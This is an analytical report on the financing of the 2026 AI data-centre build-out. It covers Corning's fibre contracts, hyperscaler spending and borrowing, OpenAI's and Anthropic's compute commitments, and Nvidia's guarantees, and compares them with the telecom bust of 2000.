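AI data centres use fibre to link tens of thousands of chips so they work as one computer. In the first quarter of 2026 Corning's optical business had sales of $1.8 billion, 36% more than a year earlier, according to AllMind AI, an investment news service. Corning therefore had to decide again whether to build factories for a boom in demand.

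This time Corning asked its customers to share the risk. In January 2026 Meta agreed to pay Corning up to $6 billion through 2030 for fibre-optic cable. Corning is using some of that money to expand a North Carolina factory that it says will be the world's largest fibre-optic cable plant. Amazon signed a multibillion-dollar agreement in June and will also invest in expanding Corning's production, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Corning and Amazon Strike Multibillion-Dollar Deal*. Corning expects that expansion to create 1,000 jobs in North Carolina. Nvidia has also agreed to support new Corning factories.

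Weeks told the Wall Street Journal that Corning's contracts with Nvidia, Meta and Amazon include terms that protect it if demand suddenly drops, according to a summary by AI Catalog. He negotiated them with the dot-com crash in mind and refused open-ended commitments that could leave Corning with all the losses. AllMind AI reports that customers will also share the costs and risks of expansion under two other large supply agreements. Neither account specifies how Corning and its customers divide the costs and risks, or the minimum a customer must buy.

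Meta has agreed to pay Corning up to $6 billion, but that maximum doesn't show how much Corning would receive if Meta needed less cable. Spread evenly over five years, $6 billion comes to $1.2 billion a year, or about a sixth of the optical business's annual run rate in early 2026.

The value of these terms depends partly on when the customer pays. Suppose a factory costs 100, and its only customer cancels all its orders on the day the factory opens. A supplier that paid for the factory itself could lose the whole 100. If the customer paid 50 in advance, the supplier loses at most 50, even if the customer has gone bankrupt. If the customer instead promised to pay 50 on cancelling, but is bankrupt and pays its creditors 20 cents on the dollar, the supplier would get only 10 and could lose 90.

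Meta's and Amazon's contributions to the factories are therefore probably the safest part of Corning's protection. Any promise to pay later is worth more from them than one from a carrier like Winstar would have been, because both earn large profits from older businesses. But a customer that can pay in full may still negotiate to pay less. Cisco held billions of dollars when it settled with its suppliers for about 61 cents on the dollar. A supplier that wants more orders has a reason to accept such an offer, and Corning sells to only a few very large data centre owners.

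These customers would also tend to cut back at the same time. If one of them changed its plans, Corning could sell the cable to another, but a general fall in AI spending would leave it without a replacement buyer. Some of that spending depends on financially weaker companies. Goldman lists OpenAI among the companies whose growing demand is driving the North Carolina expansion, and Amazon builds data centres partly to rent them to Anthropic. If those developers could not pay for their compute, Amazon would need less fibre even if its own finances were sound.

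The new plants will probably also outlast the contracts. When Meta's agreement ends in 2030, Corning will have to find new orders for the extra capacity or pay to keep it idle.

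## AI computing demand in 2026 compared with telecom demand in 2000

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (Global Rift, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. From July to September, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

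AI companies seem to be using the capacity they have, whereas telecom carriers left most of their fibre unused. The largest AI spenders are also much richer than the carriers were. But their equipment loses its value much sooner than fibre does, and in 2026 they began to borrow on a large scale.

### How full the data centres are

By 2002 carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed across the United States. There seems to be no comparable public figure for AI data centres. Cloud companies report their sales but not how busy their chips are, so the evidence is indirect.

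Most of the evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of AI computing capacity. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% from a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Google Cloud 103%, according to 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Its business customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future services. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) lists shortages of fast memory, chip packaging, networking equipment, power and building sites.

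Still, a busy data centre is weaker evidence of demand than a lit fibre. Carriers had good reason to lay spare strands, whereas chips are too expensive to buy as spares. Owners with too many chips would probably cut prices and take any work that covered the electricity bill, so their data centres would stay busy. Some of the work also brings in no money directly. Users downloaded Meta's Muse app almost 11 million times in its first 40 days, but it is free, as the economist Baker (2026) points out in *The Big Problem With AI*.

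### Revenue against spending

Amazon, Google and Microsoft took in about $110 billion from their cloud businesses in the third quarter and spent about $148 billion on equipment and buildings, not counting what Amazon spent outside its cloud business. The comparison is crude because much of the cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI, and some of the equipment runs the companies' own products, such as Google's search engine.

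Spending ahead of revenue is normal in a growing business, and estimates of the revenue eventually needed to justify it vary widely. JP Morgan estimated about $650 billion a year, indefinitely, for a 10% return, according to New Left Review. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, argues in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At that the industry needs more than $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030. Using analysts' average forecasts, the brokerage firm LPL Financial (2026) found that the business can earn good returns, but only if revenue grows by more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030, almost quadrupling.

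The spending to be recouped also keeps growing. At the start of 2026, analysts expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend roughly $480 billion that year, and by May they expected nearly $690 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027, though it may count a different group of companies.

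Zitron estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least 70% of all demand for AI compute. If that is even roughly right, the hyperscalers' order books depend heavily on these two developers. However, some of the compute they buy serves companies that can pay. Amazon told investors that customers among the 500 largest companies had increased their spending on Bedrock, its service for using AI models, almost sevenfold in a year.

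Those companies may not keep increasing their spending. *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) quotes an economist who says firms have been slow to see a payoff from AI and are growing reluctant to pay for it.

### Chips last years, fibre lasts decades

Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. Fibre can still work after decades in the ground. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note, concludes that short-lived hardware is a larger share of the cost in the AI boom than it was in the telecom boom.

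Alphabet spent about $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the quarter. Spread over six years, that comes to $5.6 billion a year. If new chips made the equipment uneconomic after three years, the yearly cost would double to about $11 billion. This is a real risk because new generations of chips are often much faster and use less power for the same work.

A surplus of chips would also clear sooner than the surplus of fibre did. If companies stopped buying, most of the extra servers would be out of date within six years and suppliers could expect orders again, whereas Corning had to wait much longer. But the owners of surplus chips would do worse than the owners of surplus fibre, because idle chips lose value every year, while a carrier could buy a bankrupt rival's cables cheaply and wait for traffic to grow.

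Some chip makers share this risk. They guarantee lenders a minimum resale value for the chips that smaller companies put up as security, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. A chip maker would have to honour the guarantee if used chips sold for less than that minimum, which would probably happen when it was also selling fewer new ones.

### The hyperscalers start to borrow

In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their businesses generated in cash.

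| Company | Planned spending, 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow, third quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 18.6 |

Together the four were about $26 billion short in the quarter. Over the previous twelve months they still had $62 billion left over, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine but would have been negative even without the fine.

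Alphabet and Meta began spending more than they took in sooner than past trends suggested. Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, Alphabet would have reached that point around early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both did so by the third quarter of 2026. PIMCO, a large bond investor, estimates that capital spending will take up about 94% of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, compared with 40% in 2023. The ratings agency S&P expects a group of six companies that includes Oracle and SpaceX to have negative cash flow in both years and to recover by 2029.

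Hyperscalers have borrowed to cover the gap. The four companies and Oracle have raised $326 billion of debt in 2026, three times the previous year's total, according to S&P figures that Global Rift cites. Across all borrowers, debt issues tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve findings reported in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). Other totals are lower, partly because they leave out some kinds of bond. One total should not be treated as part of another, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

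The hyperscalers and their suppliers have also made commitments that do not count as debt. The Fed found that seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of non-cancellable guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. Not all of that money will fall due, because a company pays on a guarantee only if the other party fails to pay.

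AI may also be a bigger boom than telecom was. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. Investment in the internet and telecom peaked at 1.1%, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Most of the AI spending is still a forecast, and companies could cut it.

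The main difference between the hyperscalers and the carriers is that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow kept their borrowing down until 2026. Oracle and CoreWeave look more like the carriers. Oracle had long-term debt of $117.7 billion at the end of August. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had liabilities of $87 billion and only $4 billion of shareholders' equity (Thoelcke 2026, *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*).

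### Is it a bubble?

"Bubble" usually means a boom in investment that later profits cannot justify. The internet was useful and growing quickly in 2000, but telecom was still a bubble. In *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026), Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, notes that many investors were right about the internet and still lost money.

The hyperscalers think they have too little capacity. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Third-quarter results support this view, since Amazon's cloud business grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years and Azure's growth rose above the previous quarter's 43%. But Amazon sells compute, so, like UUNET, it gains if customers expect a shortage. Orders also bring in money only if customers can pay, as Lucent found with Winstar.

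Global Rift accepts that demand is real but doubts that it will pay back the investment in time. It expects the test in 2027 and 2028, when depreciation (the yearly charge for equipment wearing out), refinancing and computing contracts will all weigh on these companies at once. Hyperscalers can answer that investment always costs money before it earns any, and that they are still profitable. Google Cloud kept 36% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. But that profit will come under pressure, because companies pay for chips up front and charge the cost against profit over several years. This seems the best supported of the sceptical arguments, because it holds even if demand keeps growing, as long as costs grow faster.

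Dave Vellante, an analyst writing for SiliconANGLE, thinks shortages of memory and power hide whether the industry has built too much, because buyers take what they can get at almost any price. He expects the boom to end if supply catches up before use and cash flow do. But the shortages also slow construction, which gives demand more time to catch up.

Others suspect that buyers have ordered more than they need. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, argues that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment. A company that fears a chip shortage may reserve too many chips, as Cisco's customers did when they placed double orders. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times what it plans to spend in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that Alphabet needs and how much it committed to in case of a shortage.

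There is little direct evidence of double ordering so far, and this time the losses from it could fall on buyers instead of suppliers. Cisco's customers could cancel their orders, which left Cisco with the unwanted parts. A hyperscaler with a take-or-pay contract has to pay for capacity even if it does not need it, so its supplier is protected as long as the hyperscaler can pay.

### The autumn 2026 share falls

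AI shares and bonds fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 29 October Alphabet's shares dropped 12.6%, their largest one-day fall ever. CoreWeave shares lost more than 25% in one week that month and another 11.7% the next. By late October Oracle shares were down 55% over the year.

Alphabet had just reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, so the fall in its share price does not show that demand for AI had weakened. Investors were reacting to its negative cash flow, and also to disappointing advertising revenue and a 25% fall in net profit, mostly caused by losses on shares it owned. They welcomed Microsoft's results, and Microsoft still had cash to spare. They were also still willing to invest in an AI developer. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading.

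The bond market is more worrying. Most of CoreWeave's existing debt carries interest of about 7%, but investors now want 15% to 16% to buy its ordinary bonds, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). On $1 billion of borrowing, that adds at least $80 million a year in interest. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. In September and October, the Fed asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system, and 87% named AI as a risk, up from 50% in May.

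In 2000 investors stopped funding carriers while internet traffic was still doubling every year. A weaker AI company could likewise run out of money while its data centres were full, partly because lenders feared it would fail. Its suppliers would then lose a customer.

### Price, efficiency and adoption

How much of this capacity pays for itself will depend on the price customers pay per unit of AI use, how much work each chip can do, and how quickly use grows. Revenue is use multiplied by price, and the number of chips needed is use divided by the work each chip can do.

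Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. Suppose an AI developer sells 100 units of use at a price of 1 and needs 100 chips. If each chip then becomes able to do ten times as much work, the developer needs 10 chips to supply the same 100 units.

| Growth in use | Fall in price | Revenue | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 90% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 times | 90% | 100 | 100 |
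| 20 times | 90% | 200 | 200 |
| 5 times | 70% | 150 | 50 |

If competitors force the developer to pass on the whole saving, use has to grow tenfold to keep its revenue and its need for chips unchanged. If it can keep some of the saving, as in the last row, it earns more but needs only half as many chips, so its suppliers lose orders. Better optics cut the carriers' need for cable in the same way.

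Cheaper AI should also attract more use, but nobody knows how much more. Baker thinks people are adopting AI quickly but mostly in its cheapest forms. If he is right, usage would be a poor guide to revenue, as traffic was for the telecom carriers.

A small error in the rate of adoption also compounds. Revenue that grows 30% a year, about the minimum in LPL's analysis, reaches 3.7 times its starting level after five years. At 20% a year it reaches 2.5 times, a third less. Owners of dark fibre could wait for customers, but a three-year delay in AI demand would use up half of the six years in which Alphabet expects its servers to pay for themselves.

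## OpenAI and Nvidia: spending promises and supplier money

OpenAI has promised to spend far more on computing than it earns. Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI needs, has helped OpenAI and several smaller cloud companies by buying their shares, guaranteeing leases and promising to buy computing capacity they cannot sell. Nvidia relies more on shares and guarantees than Lucent, which supported its customers mainly with loans, so Nvidia's losses would fall in different places and show up later.

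### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. He expected its run rate (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. Spread evenly, the commitments come to $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion run rate. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was about $13 billion.

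The total included both signed contracts and plans. The table gives the main deals as of late 2025. Companies measure AI data centres by the electricity they draw, so some deals were for gigawatts of chips with no published price.

| Supplier | Announced size | Status in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | Contract |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Contract |
| Amazon | $38 billion | Contract |
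| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Contracts |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Signed agreement |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Term sheet |
| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent |

The four cloud contracts come to about $610 billion, less than half of the $1.4 trillion. A letter of intent or a term sheet records what two companies hope to agree on, and either company can usually withdraw without paying. The cloud contracts are more binding, but the companies have not published their full terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would owe if it stopped buying.

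In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, less than its earlier figure, and to have revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. The two spending totals cover different periods, so the drop of more than half is not entirely a cut in planned spending. The revenue forecast requires growth of about 84% a year for five years. At 60% a year, revenue in 2030 would be about $137 billion, roughly half the forecast.

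OpenAI's revenue has been growing fast, but so has its use of cash. In the first half of 2025 it had sales of $4.3 billion and used $2.5 billion of cash, according to figures that the venture investor Tunguz cites. In the second half it sold about twice as much and used about $5.5 billion. By March 2026 its revenue was $2 billion a month, and press reports put its expected cash use for 2026 at about $25 billion, three times the 2025 figure.

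HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030 to carry out its plans. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, some of it conditional, and lowered its spending target, so the gap has probably narrowed. But if its revenue grew 60% a year instead of 84%, it would take in about $143 billion less in 2030 alone, which is more than the $122 billion it raised.

Altman responds that OpenAI is more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that too little would hurt it more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has accused some rivals of taking too much risk with such commitments.

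### From a $100 billion letter to a $30 billion stake

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The money would come in ten instalments of $10 billion, each tied to a stage of building data centres with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at the time that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". This is vendor financing, except that Nvidia would have received shares in OpenAI instead of repayment of a loan.

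Many people treated the $100 billion as settled. Two months later, Nvidia warned investors in a quarterly filing that the companies might never sign a final agreement. They did not sign one, and in February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round, alongside Amazon and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest promise to support OpenAI came in August 2026. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is building a data centre campus called PORTS-Pike in southern Ohio, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease there. Lenders to such a project must judge whether OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2040s. Nvidia considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion, then settled on a maximum of $105 billion (Fortune, 2026). It also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026)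 reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in SB Energy a few months earlier, so OpenAI's landlord is a company it helped to finance.

Nvidia has not promised to pay OpenAI's rent. It has guaranteed what the buildings will be worth, much as a car-leasing company relies on a minimum resale price. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets out the order of events:

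1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same rent.
3. If it cannot, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall, up to the limit.
5. OpenAI must repay Nvidia.

Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed that a building is worth 80 and SB Energy can sell it for only 50. Nvidia pays the difference of 30. If OpenAI is bankrupt and pays its creditors 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia recovers 6 from OpenAI and loses 24. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is therefore worth little in the one situation where Nvidia would need it.

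The search for a new tenant has a similar weakness. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that other customers could use the site because the company's chips run so many kinds of software, according to The State of AI. That would work if OpenAI failed because it lost customers to Anthropic or Google, but much less well if it failed because demand for AI computing had fallen everywhere, since few companies would then want a site that draws 4.25 gigawatts.

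The terms also limit Nvidia's risk by phasing in the guarantee as each data centre becomes ready for use. The first phase takes effect in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins early in 2028. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that the guarantee starts only once financing, land, power and computer purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

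Nvidia also gets a lot in return, because the campus will use almost only Nvidia equipment. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* quotes Kress's estimate that each generation of chips installed there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of making its products, so one generation would earn it at least $112 billion before research and other running costs. That is slightly more than the entire $105 billion it could have to pay out under the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only land, power and the building shells, so OpenAI would also need lenders or investors to pay for the chips.

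### CoreWeave and the other small clouds

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI is one of its largest customers. In September 2025 Nvidia promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell until April 2032, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia is also CoreWeave's main supplier and a shareholder, and it owns part of OpenAI.

The promise is worth less than $1 billion a year, and its total is about 7% of the $87 billion of liabilities that CoreWeave has since built up. It might get CoreWeave through a weak year but could not rescue the company if its big customers stopped paying.

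Nvidia supports other small cloud companies, known as neoclouds, in several ways:

- **Lease guarantees.** Nvidia pays the landlord if a neocloud defaults. These guarantees had a limit of $860 million in late 2025 and $3.5 billion by spring 2026.
- **Minimum payments.** Nvidia guarantees some neoclouds a minimum payment, as Kress explained to investors in August, according to Fortune (2026).
- **Renting back.** Nvidia rents computing from cloud companies for its own research. These agreements came to $12.6 billion in July 2025 and $26.0 billion three months later, according to a copy of Nvidia's accounts commentary at Boardroom Alpha, and $29 billion by July 2026.
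- **Leases in its own name.** Nvidia has signed data centre leases of about 15 years that it expects to hand over to other companies. If nobody takes them, Nvidia owes the rent.

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* reports that Nvidia made $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments up to July and invested more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies. The commitments seem to include the Ohio guarantee, so a good part of the total depends on OpenAI, which is not a neocloud.

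Nvidia rents back chips it has sold to neoclouds, much as Lucent sent money to its customer Winstar and got it back as sales. Nvidia needs computing for its research and designs chips on the machines it rents. But its rent also helps neoclouds afford more chips, and the accounts do not separate the two purposes.

### AMD's warrants

In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, granted OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and only if AMD's share price also reaches certain levels, the last of which is $600.

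A warrant works like a discount. AMD puts up no cash and guarantees nobody's debts. If OpenAI stops buying, it earns no more warrants, and AMD loses the sales but has no loan to write off. AMD's shareholders bear the cost, because each ends up owning a smaller share of the company.

The warrants would help OpenAI least in a slump, when it would most need the money. At $600 a share, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to pay for chips. But in a slump AMD's share price would fall and the remaining warrants might never pay out, while OpenAI would still owe its cloud suppliers.

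### When each kind of loss appears

If demand for AI computing fell, each kind of support would spread the losses differently.

| Support | Who loses | When the loss appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a customer | The supplier, up to what the shares are worth | Every quarter if the shares trade publicly; often much later if they do not |
| Loan or late payment | The supplier, up to what the customer owes | Early, if managers estimate the losses honestly |
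| Lease guarantee | The supplier, up to a limit, then the landlord and its lenders | When a default looks likely, perhaps years after the sale |
| Promise to buy unsold capacity | The supplier, up to the amount promised | Year by year, as the supplier pays |
| Warrant | The supplier's shareholders, through dilution, but only if the customer buys | As the supplier ships the chips, as a deduction from revenue |

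AMD has to deduct the cost of its warrants from the revenue they helped to win, so investors see both at once. A supplier that gives a guarantee reports the sale immediately but may not report a loss until much later. Nvidia received warrants from some of the companies whose leases it guaranteed. According to The State of AI, it recorded the guarantees as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether another party defaults, and described their value as immaterial. That estimate may be fair while the neoclouds are paying their rent, but such estimates can change quickly, as Lucent's did in 2001.

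Nvidia also makes short loans to customers by giving them time to pay. According to *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026), customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45 the quarter before, and owed Nvidia $63 billion. Kress said the longer terms went to certain customers with strong credit ratings. The jump was a smaller break from the past than Tunguz suggests, because Nvidia's own commentary gives 54 and 53 days for two of the eight earlier quarters that Tunguz calls steady. It would be more worrying if payment times kept rising.

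### Nvidia's exposure compared with Lucent's

Tunguz compared Nvidia with Lucent in 2025. Lucent had promised customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or 24% of a year's revenue. Nvidia's investments came to $110 billion, or 67% of a year's revenue. By that measure, Nvidia was taking almost three times Lucent's risk, but $100 billion of its total came from a letter of intent that never became a contract.

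Without that $100 billion, Nvidia's share falls to 6%. By October 2026 the share had risen again because of the Ohio guarantee. The table compares each total with revenue for the previous four quarters, which for Nvidia was $302.9 billion in July 2026 and $361.7 billion in October.

| | Amount ($ billion) | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000: loans and guarantees promised | 8.1 | 24% |
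| Lucent, 2000: amount customers had drawn | 2.0 | 6% |
| Nvidia, 2025: with the letter of intent | 110 | 67% |
| Nvidia, 2025: without it | 10 | 6% |
| Nvidia, October 2026: all guarantees | 118 | 33% |
| Nvidia, October 2026: guarantees outside Ohio | 13 | 4% |
| Nvidia, July 2026: The Information's wider count | 164.5 | 54% |
| Nvidia, July 2026: shares it owns in other companies | 101 | 33% |

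Nvidia's 33% is the closest match to Lucent's 24%, since both measure promises to customers that might cost money later. By that measure, Nvidia is somewhat more exposed than Lucent was. The wider count puts Nvidia's exposure much higher, but it includes computing that Nvidia has a use for. The value of Nvidia's stakes in other companies also includes gains since it bought them, so Nvidia would lose less cash than the table suggests if they became worthless.

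Lucent had already paid out some of what it promised by 2000, but Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Most of the guarantees will not take effect until 2028 or later. This is good for Nvidia today, but it also means the guarantees are untested.

Nvidia is in a much better position to absorb losses than Lucent was. It made a profit of $125 billion in the two quarters to October, more than the $118 billion it could owe on all its guarantees. Lucent made a profit of $1.4 billion from its continuing businesses in fiscal 2000, about a sixth of what it had promised customers. Tunguz also notes that Nvidia's four largest customers generated $451 billion of cash from their operations in 2024, whereas many of Lucent's newer customers were rapidly spending borrowed money.

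Kress told investors in August that "our risk is limited", because other customers could use the same equipment if a partner changed its plans. She expected AI developers to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. The true share is probably larger, because hyperscalers also buy Nvidia's chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia also cites the cloud industry's order backlog as evidence of demand, and put it at more than $2 trillion in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon came to $588 billion when they were signed. If most of that is still in the backlog, more than a quarter of the total consists of promises from one company that does not yet earn enough to keep them. Lucent's managers made a similar mistake when they took sales financed by the company's own loans as a sign of healthy demand.

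### Nvidia's $390 billion of orders for parts

Nvidia's promises to its suppliers are more than three times as large as its guarantees, which have had most of the attention. Nvidia has other companies make its chips, so it has to reserve factory capacity and buy memory well ahead. Its supply commitments were $50 billion in October 2025, $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. By October 2026 they had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), more than Nvidia's revenue for the whole previous year.

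Nvidia has forecast that its revenue will grow 75% in fiscal 2028, to about $740 billion if fiscal 2027 ends as it expects. At its current margins, the parts and manufacturing for those sales would cost about $185 billion, so the $390 billion would cover roughly two years at that level. If revenue stayed flat instead, the same amount would cover almost four years, and Nvidia releases new generations of chips much more often than that.

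Cisco made the same kind of commitment on a smaller scale in 2000, which cost it $2.25 billion. Much of Nvidia's commitment is for memory, which other computer makers can use. But Nvidia would be trying to resell it in a slump, when the price would probably have fallen. Nvidia might persuade its suppliers to accept less than the full amount, as Cisco did.

Nvidia had $56.6 billion of cash and securities in July 2026, about a fifth of its supply commitments at the time. It spent $28.1 billion on share buybacks and dividends in the next quarter. Cisco's cash and investments in 2001 were about eight times its inventory charge. Nvidia could stop buying back shares as soon as orders weakened, and its profits are large enough to rebuild its cash quickly if it acted early.

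### After Huang

Huang, who had championed the customer financing, left Nvidia in November 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive. *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call* (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026) reported that the board has ruled out bringing him back. Nvidia's shares fell more than 36% in the month to 17 November, even though its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. The company said it would file its full quarterly report in the coming weeks, not on results day as it usually does, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026).

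Nvidia's existing guarantees are contracts that bind it whoever runs the company, but new ones are less certain. Kress said Nvidia would remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). In *Nvidia, post-Huang*, Nandlall (2026) thinks a slowdown in this support could shift capacity from smaller cloud companies to the hyperscalers.

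A more cautious Nvidia would take on less risk but might sell less. In the quarter to July its sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the previous quarter, while data centre sales to everyone else, including the neoclouds, grew 25%. Its sales are therefore growing fastest among the customers most likely to need its financial help. Lucent faced the same choice between risk and sales in late 2000, after its customers had run out of money.

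Nvidia may be able to pass some of the risk to others. In August it announced partnerships with six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure over time. The firms had not yet signed final agreements. But investors who are asking more than 15% to lend to CoreWeave may want a guarantee from Nvidia before lending to similar companies, which would return much of the risk to Nvidia.

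## Anthropic: warnings about over-buying, then very large contracts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in December 2025 and February 2026 that an AI developer could bankrupt itself by ordering too much compute. The newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts for $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure. Anthropic may have dropped its caution, or it may have had good reason to raise its forecast, since its revenue run rate had grown about sevenfold during the year.

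### How a one-year error bankrupts the buyer

A developer has to reserve data centres one or two years before it can use them. Amodei discussed what this means for Anthropic with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic started 2026 with a revenue run rate of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, the run rate would reach $100 billion within a year and $1 trillion a year after that. To serve that demand, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year in advance, and a five-year contract would cost $5 trillion.

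For a buyer that places that order, the last column adds up the shortfall between revenue and the compute bill until revenue catches up. It excludes all other costs.

| What happens | Revenue at the end of 2027 ($ billion a year) | Total shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth, on time | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tenfold growth, five weeks late | 800 | 10 |
| Fivefold growth | 250 | 395 |
| Tenfold growth, one year late | 100 | 610 |
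| Growth stops at $800 billion | 800 | 200 a year for five years |

Amodei told Patel that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the buyer, and that there was "no hedge on earth" against it. That is true if growth stops at $800 billion, but not if it is only a little late. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, it climbs from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, and a company of that size could probably borrow the missing $10 billion. A one-year delay would leave a shortfall of $610 billion, more than four times the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

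Amodei calls the range of possible revenues a "cone of uncertainty", a term from hurricane forecasting, because the range widens the further ahead one looks. If revenue could grow anywhere from threefold to tenfold a year, a business with $10 billion in annual revenue could have between $30 billion and $100 billion after one year, and between $90 billion and $1 trillion after two. A developer may have to order its data centres two years ahead.

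Amodei planned to buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars of yearly revenue, but not trillions, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. The purchases would cover strong growth, but not another full tenfold increase in a year. He thought Anthropic was fairly safe because its margins were good and business customers are steadier than consumers. He suspected that some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet".

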